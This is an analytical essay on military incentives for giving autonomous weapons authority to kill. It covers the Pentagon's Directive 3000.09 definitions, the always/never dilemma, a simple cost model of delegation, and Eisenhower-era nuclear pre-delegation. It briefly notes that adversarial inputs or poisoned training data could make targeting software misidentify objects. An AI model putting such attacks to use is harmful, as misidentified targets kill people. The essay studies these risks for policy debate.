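# Do Military Incentives Favor or Resist Giving AI Weapons the Authority to Kill?

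## What it means to give a machine authority to kill

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. Since 1980, the US Navy has had a gun that can shoot down incoming missiles on its own. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Schneider interviewed in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, counts about 40 militaries that have deployed autonomous weapons. More recently, image-recognition software has become good enough to pick out a target such as a Russian tank, so an army can send a weapon into an area to look for a target that nobody has yet seen.

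Every such weapon takes over some of the lethal authority that officers used to keep for themselves. Lethal authority is the right to decide to attack a particular target. Armed forces have reasons to hand it over, because a weapon that needs no operator keeps working when an enemy jams the radio link and reacts faster than a person can. But it may attack the wrong thing when nobody can stop it. People who study nuclear command call this kind of conflict the always/never dilemma, since commanders want weapons that always fire on proper orders and never fire otherwise.

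How far armed forces have already gone in delegating the decision to kill depends on what counts as delegation, and governments disagree about that. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no settled definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Most arguments start from an American policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09.

### The American definitions

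Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it the world's first policy on the subject; Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote it a decade later. The rewritten directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Some autonomous weapons are supervised, meaning that a person watches and can stop the weapon before the damage becomes unacceptable.

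The 2012 definition used the term "human operator", and the 2023 one uses "operator", according to the wording quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The new text's glossary defines an operator as a person, so the deletion is less ominous than it looks.

The word "select" matters much more. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and rank possible targets, choose when to fire and guide itself to the target. It still counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator chooses the specific target or target group to attack. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. An officer who orders a weapon to destroy any tank of a certain model in a certain valley has therefore set a rule, and the weapon selects the targets.

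### Five steps of an attack

In an attack, a person or machine has to find a possible target, identify it, decide to attack it, and fire. There may also be a chance to stop the attack before the weapon hits. Machines already perform each of these steps in at least one weapon. Three of Horowitz's examples show how differently the steps can be divided between people and machines.

The first example is a missile that homes on radar signals. A pilot launches it after deciding that an enemy radar is probably a legitimate target. The missile flies a certain distance, switches on its seeker, detects a radar and flies into it. Nobody supervises it after launch, and Horowitz told Schneider that the radar might be on the roof of a school. The Pentagon still classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous because a human selects the target and crews use tactics that make it likely, though not certain,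 that only that target will be in the seeker's view.

The Navy's Phalanx gun normally has a human controller. If more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode in which software picks out and shoots at each one. A loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area before it strikes, has more autonomy. It flies to the area, turns on its sensor and runs each image through a classifier trained on one kind of target. The drone attacks if an image matches and otherwise moves on to the next.

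| Step | Radar-homing missile | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Searching drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Pilot first, then the seeker | Software | Software |
| Identify | Pilot first, then the seeker | Software | Software |
| Decide | Pilot | Operator chooses the mode, software chooses each target | Operator chooses the area and type, software chooses each target |
| Fire | Pilot launches | Software | Operator launches, software makes the attack |
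| Stop | Nobody, after launch | Operator | Nobody, after launch |

The bottom row does not match the official categories. The gun counts as autonomous even though a sailor can switch it off, while the missile counts as semi-autonomous even though nobody can call it back. An armed force can give up the power to decide on an attack and keep the power to stop it, or the reverse. With the searching drone it gives up both, which is why most of the controversy is about weapons of that kind.

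Horowitz thinks human judgment is present in all of these cases, because a commander authorized the use of force and a trained operator launched the weapon or switched on the mode. That is right about accountability but less convincing about who chose the target. It becomes weaker as the weapon searches for longer and over a wider area, because the situation the operator judged may have changed by the time the weapon fires. Horowitz accepts some of this, and finds autonomy easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. Software that attacks ships or aircraft is easier to defend than software that attacks individual people, and the hardest to defend is software that must judge whether a person is a combatant. Horowitz expects that an autonomous tank would need a good deal of human oversight and a narrow mission.

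### What the directive requires

The central rule requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, all of which must pass realistic testing and a legal review. A weapon must also finish its attacks within a time and area that match its commander's intent. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator.

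Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, and so are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they target objects and not people. A similar exemption covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles, and another covers certain non-lethal systems. The missile and the ship's gun are therefore exempt, but the searching drone is not. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military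 need.

The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, places no limits on research or prototypes, and does not require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. Horowitz writes that the drafters left the phrase out on purpose, because it implies continuous oversight that even existing precision weapons do not have. American officials have opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" for much the same reason. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, 42 states endorsed that phrase in a joint statement in September 2025. "Meaningful" suggests a minimum level of human involvement, while "appropriate" leaves the level to be settled weapon by weapon.

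The directive's glossary defines minimizing failure in a way that bears directly on the always/never dilemma. The term means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. It expressly does not mean "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The Pentagon has thus stated in writing that it will accept some unintended attacks so that the weapon can still fight, but it has not stated how many.

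A permissive rule can still slow people down. Lawfare reported that some Pentagon leaders read the 2012 review as a de facto barrier to building autonomous weapons at all. The 2023 revision expanded the policy from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise project managers, but advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that it added no major new limits. Two years later, Horowitz was still complaining that officials believed in prohibitions that did not exist. Some of the caution inside the institution has therefore come from misunderstanding the rules, and it could disappear quickly if a secretary of defense set out to correct the misunderstanding.

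### The text in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells agencies to speed up AI adoption, remove unnecessary barriers to it, and make sure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September 3 deadline, so an update may already have replaced the definitions above.

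On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also makes "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. Read strictly, the requirement to supervise and intervene would be hard for the searching drone to meet, because nobody can recall it. Yet the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons. The bill it drew on, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable. The committee's draft had not reached the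 Senate floor when NOTUS covered it in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

The definitions are also in dispute. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in the CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy*, want the term "autonomous weapon" to cover the software that gathers sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once, as well as the drone that carries the explosive. They argue that the lethal decision is moving into that software, which a rule about munitions will not cover. The existing definitions may already cover part of the problem, since a drone that attacks a target chosen by software alone is not attacking one that an operator selected. They cover less if a person nominally approves the software's list. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update and points to a different weakness: some weapons that could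 operate with full autonomy are semi-autonomous only because policy has them used that way. The directive's flowchart supports this point, since it includes the question of whether a weapon is "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous. A change of orders could quickly turn such a weapon into an autonomous one, though formally the new use would need senior approval.

Loose terms also make it hard to tell how much lethal authority armies have given to machines. Bondar and Mande write that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone, but later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements can be true if the first uses a stricter definition of autonomy.

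### Whose incentives

The people who set military policy, command, fight, and buy or sell weapons have different preferences about giving machines the authority to kill. They also face the consequences of different mistakes.

Political leaders can order faster adoption, as the White House did in 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already called for an "AI-first" force in January. Leaders also answer to voters for wars and civilian deaths. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, stressed the need to respond to what adversaries are building.

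Senior commanders are responsible for what their weapons hit. Horowitz argues that this makes them conservative, because nobody wants weapons to work more than the people whose lives depend on them, and unreliable weapons serve those people badly. The argument is strong for operators and field commanders. Horowitz concedes that it is weaker for senior leaders, who are not necessarily subject to the procedures, training and incentives that discipline troops.

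Front-line units want whatever works now. According to Bondar and Mande, a single small attack drone in Ukraine can require three to six people, so a unit short of soldiers has a clear reason to automate. That reason applies as much to flying, navigation and paperwork as to target selection. Ukraine's battle-management software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas, and it grew as units asked for more.

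Procurement offices get credit for delivering equipment, and the Pentagon has been creating new ones. In July 2026 Hegseth ordered the appointment of a manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the top (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a target of October 1, 2027 for initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). An existing body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and its budget request for fiscal 2027 was roughly $54 billion. Careers and budgets in these organizations will depend on the spread of unmanned systems, although such systems can remain under remote control throughout. The Pentagon's operational test office, by contrast, is responsible for finding out what does not work, and the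 same year's budget request proposed cutting its funds by two-thirds.

Suppliers mostly want to sell, and each drone maker has a commercial interest in its own control software, but suppliers do not always push toward autonomy. The AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in 2026, partly over the use of its models in "fully autonomous weapons". Horowitz thought the phrase was badly chosen but found it reasonable to hold that large language models were not reliable enough for the task.

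### What counts as evidence

Public statements are a poor guide to what armed forces will do. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive contains no such rule. Written commitments also deserve some suspicion. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon weapons and other AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, as Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

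Conduct is better evidence, though each kind needs careful interpretation. If an army fields a weapon that can select its own targets, someone has paid for the option to delegate. The army may not use that option, so it matters more whether crews switch the autonomous mode on, in what circumstances, and whether they switch it off again afterward. Limits on area, time or type of target suggest resistance when they make the weapon less useful in combat, but show very little when they rule out only what nobody wanted to do. Canceled programs are the hardest to interpret, because expense and technical failure end programs far more often than moral objections do.

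Much of this evidence is secret. After the 2023 revision, Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to tell DefenseScoop which weapons had gone through senior review or would do so (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the department approves few autonomous weapons or many. Congress has since given itself a partial view. The fiscal 2026 defense act contains a section on notification of waivers under the directive (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). A waiver would be unusually good evidence because it would record that a named official judged a particular weapon too urgent to wait for review.

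## The demand that weapons always fire when ordered and never otherwise

The political scientist Peter Feaver named the always/never dilemma in 1992, in work on how governments control nuclear weapons. "Always" fails if an enemy destroys the weapons before anyone can use them, kills the leaders, or cuts them off from their forces. "Never" fails through accidents caused by careless handling or bad design, and through unauthorized use, when military personnel fire without permission. In *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, Arceneaux (2015) distinguishes two motives for unauthorized use. An officer may defy the chain of command for private ends, or a field commander in a crisis may believe that firing is the only way to avoid defeat. Engineers face the same two demands when they design warheads. *Always/Never*, a Sandia National Laboratories documentary on the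 history of nuclear weapons safety, covers this work.

### Positive and negative control

Positive control measures, such as hardened radio links and missiles that can survive a first strike, ensure that forces can use a weapon when the proper authority orders it. Negative control measures prevent accidental or unauthorized use. The best known is the permissive action link, a lock built into a warhead that needs the right code and allows only a few attempts. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019) notes that such locks only delay someone determined to get past them. Another is the two-person rule, which almost every nuclear-armed country claims to follow in some form, according to *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019). For instance, two people may each have to enter part of a code, or a second official may have to confirm the order.

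These measures conflict because every lock, code and confirming official is one more thing that can be missing when an attack comes. If everyone who knows the code is dead, the lock that stops a rogue officer also stops a loyal one. Removing the lock creates the opposite problem. Leaders sometimes authorize a commander in advance to fire if they cannot be reached, and that commander must then hold everything needed to issue a valid order, with only personal integrity to prevent its misuse. Feaver and Geers point out in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that such a commander could make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone further down the chain.

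The balance is easiest to see when a force is cut off from its leaders. A force built around negative control fails safe, because it cannot fire without their order. A government that expects to lose its communications early may see this as failing "impotent", in Narang's phrase. A force built around positive control fails deadly, because the people who hold the weapons can still use them.

Some measures help with both demands. A radio link that survives an attack lets leaders either order a launch or withhold one, so the trade-off is mildest where communications are good. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that automation can also help, for example by processing warnings faster and so leaving leaders more time to think. But it cites the view of Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear accidents, that meeting both demands in full is effectively "impossible".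 Cost is part of the reason. Feaver and Geers judge that a communications network able to withstand every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, while giving permission in advance is essentially free.

Writers on AI use "positive control" in conflicting senses. Horowitz and colleagues use "positive human control" over nuclear weapons to mean that a person retains control of the decision, which is closer to negative control in Feaver's scheme. Arceneaux found similar inconsistency among nuclear specialists.

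### Assertive and delegative arrangements

Governments balance these two demands mainly by deciding who holds the weapons and who may order their use. Under assertive control, political leaders keep physical control of the weapons and the decision to use them. Under delegative control, lower-level commanders have both. *The Fulcrum of Fragility* (Arceneaux and Feaver, 2022) associates assertive control with fewer accidents and unauthorized launches but a slower response, and delegative control with the reverse.

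Most real command arrangements change over time. Somebody at the bottom of the chain has to launch the missile, so every state must hand over the ability to fire at some point, and Narang argues that the useful question is when. Pakistan probably keeps its weapons under tight central control in peacetime, but would hand over at least its battlefield missiles early in a crisis, since India might cut the communication links to them. China seems to wait much longer, perhaps until after it has absorbed a nuclear strike. Both descriptions are inferences from public information about very secret systems. Arceneaux and Feaver call the pattern of handing over control early in a crisis conditional control. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that early delegation makes nuclear use in the crisis more likely, even if neither side has crossed the other's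 declared red line.

Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the authority to fire, which is legal, from the ability to fire, which is physical. They find that governments usually keep authority at a much higher level than ability. A submarine crew, for example, may be able to launch a missile without having the right to. Software widens this gap, since the crew of a weapon that is semi-autonomous only by policy has the ability and lacks only the authority.

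### Civilian control as a third demand

Feaver later described the problem as a trilemma, because political leaders also insist on far stricter civilian control over nuclear weapons than over ordinary ones. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* explains that in the United States only the president can order their use. That rule makes "always" harder to guarantee, since an enemy who kills or isolates one person may paralyze the whole force. Giving permission in advance reduces this risk, but it makes "never" harder to guarantee and weakens civilian control, although presidents can make the permission as narrow as they like and revoke it once communications return.

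Feaver's early article, *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, relied on deduction because reliable data on new nuclear states were scarce. It predicted that governments with firm control over their armed forces could risk delegating. Arceneaux later compared that prediction with India and Pakistan and found the opposite. Firm civilian control went with assertive arrangements, while a military that intervened in politics could build more responsive ones. The threats each country faced explained less than Feaver had expected. Two countries are limited evidence, but the result suggests that officers who write their own nuclear rules tend to favor "always" over "never".

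Officers may not lean the same way on AI weapons. They gain power when a president delegates a nuclear decision to them, but when they delegate the choice of target to software, they give up power while remaining responsible for the result. Automation can even help political leaders guard against their own officers. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them.

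Civilian control also works differently for ordinary weapons, since no president approves each target in a war. Politicians control autonomous weapons mostly through rules about which types the armed forces may buy and where they may use them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was partly about who sets such limits. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, concluded from the dispute that the United States must adopt AI faster and keep it under human control when fighting happens at machine speed. These requirements are close to "always" and "never", but they apply to AI as a whole.

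### The dilemma in an AI weapon

With an AI weapon, the dilemma arises over each target, because the commander has usually already decided to use force and only the choice of targets remains. If a valid target appears and no human decision arrives in time, because the link is down or events move too fast, a weapon that needs that decision fails safe. It doesn't fire when it should, which violates "always", and the target escapes or strikes first. Letting a weapon choose its own targets lets it fail deadly, and it violates "never" if it attacks the wrong thing.

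Feaver's two kinds of unwanted use, unauthorized and accidental, don't apply neatly to autonomous weapons. Software has no private goals and does not panic when facing defeat, so it removes the motives for unauthorized use that Arceneaux lists, though a hacker could still cause such use. Accidents become harder to define. If an autonomous drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and attacks it, nobody decided to attack a bus, but every part may have worked as designed and every person may have followed orders.

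Governments also have little experience of letting a machine make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, which monitored sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and checked whether the leadership could still communicate. If the leadership could not, the system passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). Lewis and Tertrais likewise write that someone must switch on the Russian version and that a person remains involved in the decision. The nuclear record is therefore much better evidence about delegating to subordinates than about delegating to software.

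Keeping a person in the decision does not guarantee that a weapon never fires when it shouldn't. In 2003, American crews of Patriot air-defense missiles had the final say over firing but still shot down two friendly aircraft because they trusted their radar system. A fair assessment has to compare a machine's errors with those people actually make.

### Few warheads and many drones

The analogy with nuclear weapons fails most obviously on numbers. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in a statement reported by Reuters that Ukraine alone sent about a million drones to the front in 2024. That is roughly a hundred drones for every warhead in those stockpiles. People flew nearly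 all of the drones, so the figure indicates only how widely an army could delegate firing decisions to AI.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, whereas drones attack every day. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) describes cheap semi-autonomous drones as already reshaping battlefields in Ukraine and the Middle East. Frequent use gives armies a record of how often the weapon works and how often it errs, which nuclear planners have never had. Armies can compare versions, restrict the bad ones and correct mistakes. Such a record is better than a guess, though one from one battlefield may mislead on the next.

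The harm from one error differs even more. A single unwanted nuclear launch could kill millions of people, which makes it very hard to decide how safe is safe enough. A small drone that attacks the wrong vehicle may kill everyone inside, but armies have always accepted some errors of that size. Feaver and Geers, who tested the nuclear analogy on cyber weapons, similarly expected the always/never dilemma to apply less strictly there, because cyberattacks happen constantly and pose no immediate, apocalyptic threat. For drones, too, "never" in practice means "rarely enough", as the American directive's phrase about an acceptable level of unintended attacks strongly implies.

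This is less reassuring when an army has many such weapons. If a million drones each made one attack a year and one attack in a thousand hit the wrong target, the army would make a thousand wrong attacks a year. Many of these could happen at once, because drones of one type share software and can share a fault, whereas human pilots are unlikely to all make the same mistake at the same moment. Horowitz and colleagues recount that in 2007 a software error made eight F-22 fighters lose navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications as they crossed the international date line.

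Newer systems have also failed together. In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats failed to follow their instructions, so they automatically idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarized a Wall Street Journal report. The boats ran Lattice, software from the American defense company Anduril, which replied that its failures were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests. The same core software supports systems that track and intercept drones and, according to a distinctly promotional article in Seapower (2026), sensors on the seabed. A fault in the shared code could therefore affect several types of equipment.

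In both incidents the machines stopped working properly, which violated the "always" requirement. A shared fault in target recognition would violate the "never" requirement across a whole fleet at once. The nuclear analogy overstates the danger of a single drone, but it becomes more useful as an army runs more weapons on the same software.

### A model of the choice

If the harm from errors is finite, an army can weigh it against the harm from missed targets. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this tradeoff.

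When a weapon comes across an object that might be a valid target, it either decides for itself whether to attack or waits for a human and does not fire if no decision arrives in time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the object is a valid target | 0.8 |
| B | Value of hitting a valid target | 1 |
| C | Cost of hitting a wrong one | 10 |
| t_m, t_h | Chance that the machine (m) or human (h) attacks a valid target | 0.7, 0.9 |
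| f_m, f_h | Chance that the machine (m) or human (h) attacks an invalid object | 0.10, 0.02 |
| q | Chance that a human decision arrives in time | Varies |

The army does better to delegate when

p·t_m·B − (1−p)·f_m·C > q[p·t_h·B − (1−p)·f_h·C]

The left side is the average value of letting the machine decide, which is the gain from the valid targets it attacks minus the loss from its errors. The right side is the same sum for a human, multiplied by the chance that the human decides in time. If the human doesn't, no shot is fired and the value is zero.

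With the numbers above, delegating to the machine gains 0.56 from valid targets and loses 0.20 through errors, for a net value of 0.36. A human decision that arrives in time is worth 0.72 minus 0.04, or 0.68. Waiting for a human is therefore worth 0.68q, where q is the probability that the decision arrives in time, so delegation is better when q is below about 0.53.

In this example, the human finds more of the valid targets than the machine and makes a fifth as many errors, but the army still delegates once nearly half of the human's decisions arrive too late. A military can thus rightly prefer human control and still have a reason to hand the decision over. Slow decisions and broken links strengthen that reason by lowering q.

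Among 1,000 such objects, 800 would be valid targets and 200 would not. With q at 0.5, the human-controlled weapon attacks 360 valid targets and 2 wrong ones, while the autonomous weapon attacks 560 valid targets and 20 wrong ones. Delegating therefore adds 200 valid attacks and 18 wrong ones. If one wrong attack cancels the value of ten valid ones, the army comes out slightly ahead. But the number of wrong attacks also rises tenfold, which matters to anyone who cares about the "never" half of the demand.

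The answer depends heavily on C.

| Cost of a wrong hit (C) | Value of delegating | Value of a human decision in time | Delegate when q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 28 | 0 | 0.61 | Never |
| 50 | −0.44 | 0.52 | Never |

Above 28, the machine's errors do more harm than its hits do good, so holding fire is better than delegating even if the link is completely dead. Only the ratio of C to B matters, so a more valuable target has the same effect as a less harmful mistake. This is one reason a ship's crew facing an incoming missile will accept automatic fire that an infantry unit in a town might refuse.

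The setting also matters because p falls when the weapon searches a wider area where more of the objects are civilian. If p drops below about 0.59 and the other numbers stay the same, delegation is worse than holding fire, though a human decision is still better than holding fire until p drops below about 0.18. A commander can therefore make delegation safer without improving the software by confining the weapon to a place where almost everything is a valid target.

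An army may also have a third choice, similar to conditional control of nuclear weapons. It can let a human decide whenever the link works and let the machine decide only when no answer comes. If q is 0.8, human control alone is worth about 0.54 and full delegation about 0.36, but the combination is worth about 0.62. In this simple setting, the combination is better than human control alone at any q below 1, as long as C is below 28. The incentive to build an autonomous mode is therefore much stronger than one would expect from the threshold of 0.53, even for an army that hopes to use it rarely. The combination works only if the weapon can detect that no decision is coming before the target gets away. It also lets an enemy choose when the machine takes over by jamming the link.

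The army could instead spend its money on raising q through better links and more operators. This would reduce the reason to delegate, just as better communications would reduce the need for advance permission to use nuclear weapons. Autonomy will look attractive where these improvements cost more than software.

### What the model leaves out

The model takes averages, so its result doesn't depend on whether errors come one at a time or all together. Among the 200 invalid objects, an error rate of 0.10 produces 20 wrong attacks on average. If the errors are independent, the actual number will usually be between about 12 and 28. Suppose instead that the software has a one-in-ten chance of containing a flaw that makes it attack all 200. The average is still 20 and the rule gives the same answer, but there is now a one-in-ten chance of 200 wrong attacks and otherwise there are none. A flawed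 system might also make no errors in tests that never reproduce the conditions that trigger the flaw.

The error rate is also fixed in the model, but an enemy will try to raise it. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that specially prepared inputs could make image-recognition networks misidentify objects with high confidence, and that an attacker might corrupt training data. In the example, a trick that raised f_m from 0.10 to 0.28 would eliminate all the value of delegation. The enemy could then repeat the trick against every copy of the software until someone noticed and fixed the flaw.

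Escalation is also missing. An attack on the wrong ship could do far more harm during a tense standoff than in the middle of a war, because it might start one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has written two books on military AI, compared autonomous forces with the trading programs behind stock-market "flash crashes". He asked whether interactions between such forces could become a "flash war" that people struggle to control. No value of C for a single encounter can account for that danger, because it arises from how two sides' machines react to each other.

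This account may also omit a benefit, because a threat can be valuable even if the weapon never fires. In Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiments, British members of Parliament and members of the public judged Russian nuclear threats in an imagined invasion of Estonia. The results gave some inconsistent evidence that automated threats were more credible or effective than threats that left the decision to people. It is unclear whether anything similar holds for drones.

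Finally, B and C are the decider's own valuations, and much of the harm may fall on other people. The commander weighs a civilian's death only so far as law, conscience, discipline or politics makes them do so. Suppose a wrong hit does 40 units of harm in total, but the commander counts only 10. The commander will prefer delegation whenever q is below 0.53, but for everyone together delegation is worth −0.24, and it would be better to let the target go.

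## How nuclear powers authorised subordinates to fire in advance

In the 1950s, American leaders faced a similar choice about generals rather than software. A surprise Soviet attack might kill the president or cut Washington off from its forces before anyone could order a reply. President Dwight Eisenhower responded with pre-delegation, which is permission given in advance to use force under stated conditions without further approval.

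Pre-delegation departed from a rule that was still new. On August 10, 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, President Harry Truman ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs without explicit approval, and since 1948 formal policy has reserved the decision for the president. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, treats pre-delegation as an exception to that norm, but one that still assumes someone higher up held the authority first.

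### Eisenhower's instructions

Eisenhower started with air defense, and by 1956 commanders had standing permission to use nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack. A much broader authorization followed on May 22, 1957, and State and Defense department officials spent more than two years turning it into instructions that a general could act on.

The historian William Burr published those instructions for the National Security Archive, a research group that gets government records declassified. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the attacks that could trigger the instructions, including missiles launched at the United States from a submarine, a major assault on large American forces abroad, and a nuclear attack on the United States itself. The permission lasted only until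 the commander could reach the president or a successor.

For forces overseas, the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. If Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks alone, the American commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons.

Eisenhower worried about careless wording and wrote parts of the instructions himself. In June 1958, he objected that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them. The version for the Atlantic commander, in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, also required that crews of retaliatory aircraft know they might be recalled before reaching their targets, which was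 not possible with missiles.

### The commanders who held it

Feaver and Geers write that at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven commanders of three- or four-star rank could launch nuclear weapons on their own authority. They included the heads of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic and the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, General Lauris Norstad had advance permission to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

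Not all of these officers shared Eisenhower's caution. General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission in 1957 that if the Russians massed their planes for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. The conditions Eisenhower later approved all required an attack to have already begun.

The authority also passed further down the chain of command than Eisenhower had intended. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the time, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, gave similar permission to the next level of command. Radio contact between Hawaii and Washington failed for part of every day, and Felt's own ships and bases regularly lost contact with Hawaii, so the reason for delegating authority to Felt also applied to his subordinates. By 1968, the official instructions explained how a top commander's authority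 would pass to someone else if he became unavailable.

### The 1968 revision

By 1964 the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. President Lyndon Johnson approved an updated version that March, understanding it to be basically the same as Eisenhower's. Four years later, his advisers wanted to change it substantially.

*U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes President Johnson's meeting with his advisers on October 14, 1968. If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, the standing orders called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, whichever country had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Defense Secretary Clark Clifford proposed letting commanders strike only one of the two countries and limit their response to a small or accidental attack. He also proposed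 responding to a conventional attack without nuclear weapons and splitting the orders into two documents. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson that the old arrangement "was dangerous". The Joint Chiefs all agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

Even a commander who followed this plan exactly might have destroyed a country that had done nothing. Officials had written a rule for a situation they could barely imagine, and it apparently remained in force for at least four years. People who program a weapon to choose its own targets take a similar risk, but without the possibility that a general would refuse an absurd order.

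The Joint Chiefs' support is harder to interpret because the new plan was less destructive than the old one but also gave commanders more discretion.

### What remains secret

The United States reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the permissions it had granted since the 1950s. What happened next is unclear. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became an authority on nuclear command, said that the Clinton administration quietly scaled back pre-delegation around 1993 but left the codes in military custody. In 1998, sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of pre-delegation still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). Burr wrote in 2012 that plans to keep a line of successors alive might have replaced pre-delegation.

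Much of the older record is missing too. The Pentagon apparently resisted releasing all of Eisenhower's instructions because some passages related to war plans still in effect in 2001. The entire section on operational limitations is blank in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, so outsiders cannot judge how tightly Eisenhower restricted the force with the most weapons. Censors have blacked out most of the 1964 instructions, and the public record does not show whether Richard Nixon kept Johnson's changes.

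The secrecy misled even people who might have been expected to know. Gerald Miller, a retired vice admiral, told Congress in 1976 of "serious doubt" that Eisenhower had delegated nuclear authority. Outsiders had no official documents to settle the matter until the National Security Archive published *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* in 1998. Official silence today about delegating to machines should likewise carry little weight as evidence.

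### Arguments for and against

Feaver and Geers defend pre-delegation mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. One is the legal line of succession, which runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet. A nuclear attack might kill many of these people at once, and few of the survivors would know the war plans. Another is to pass military command from the president to the defense secretary and then down through the officers. This is legally doubtful, and several people could each believe they were in charge as communications failed and returned.

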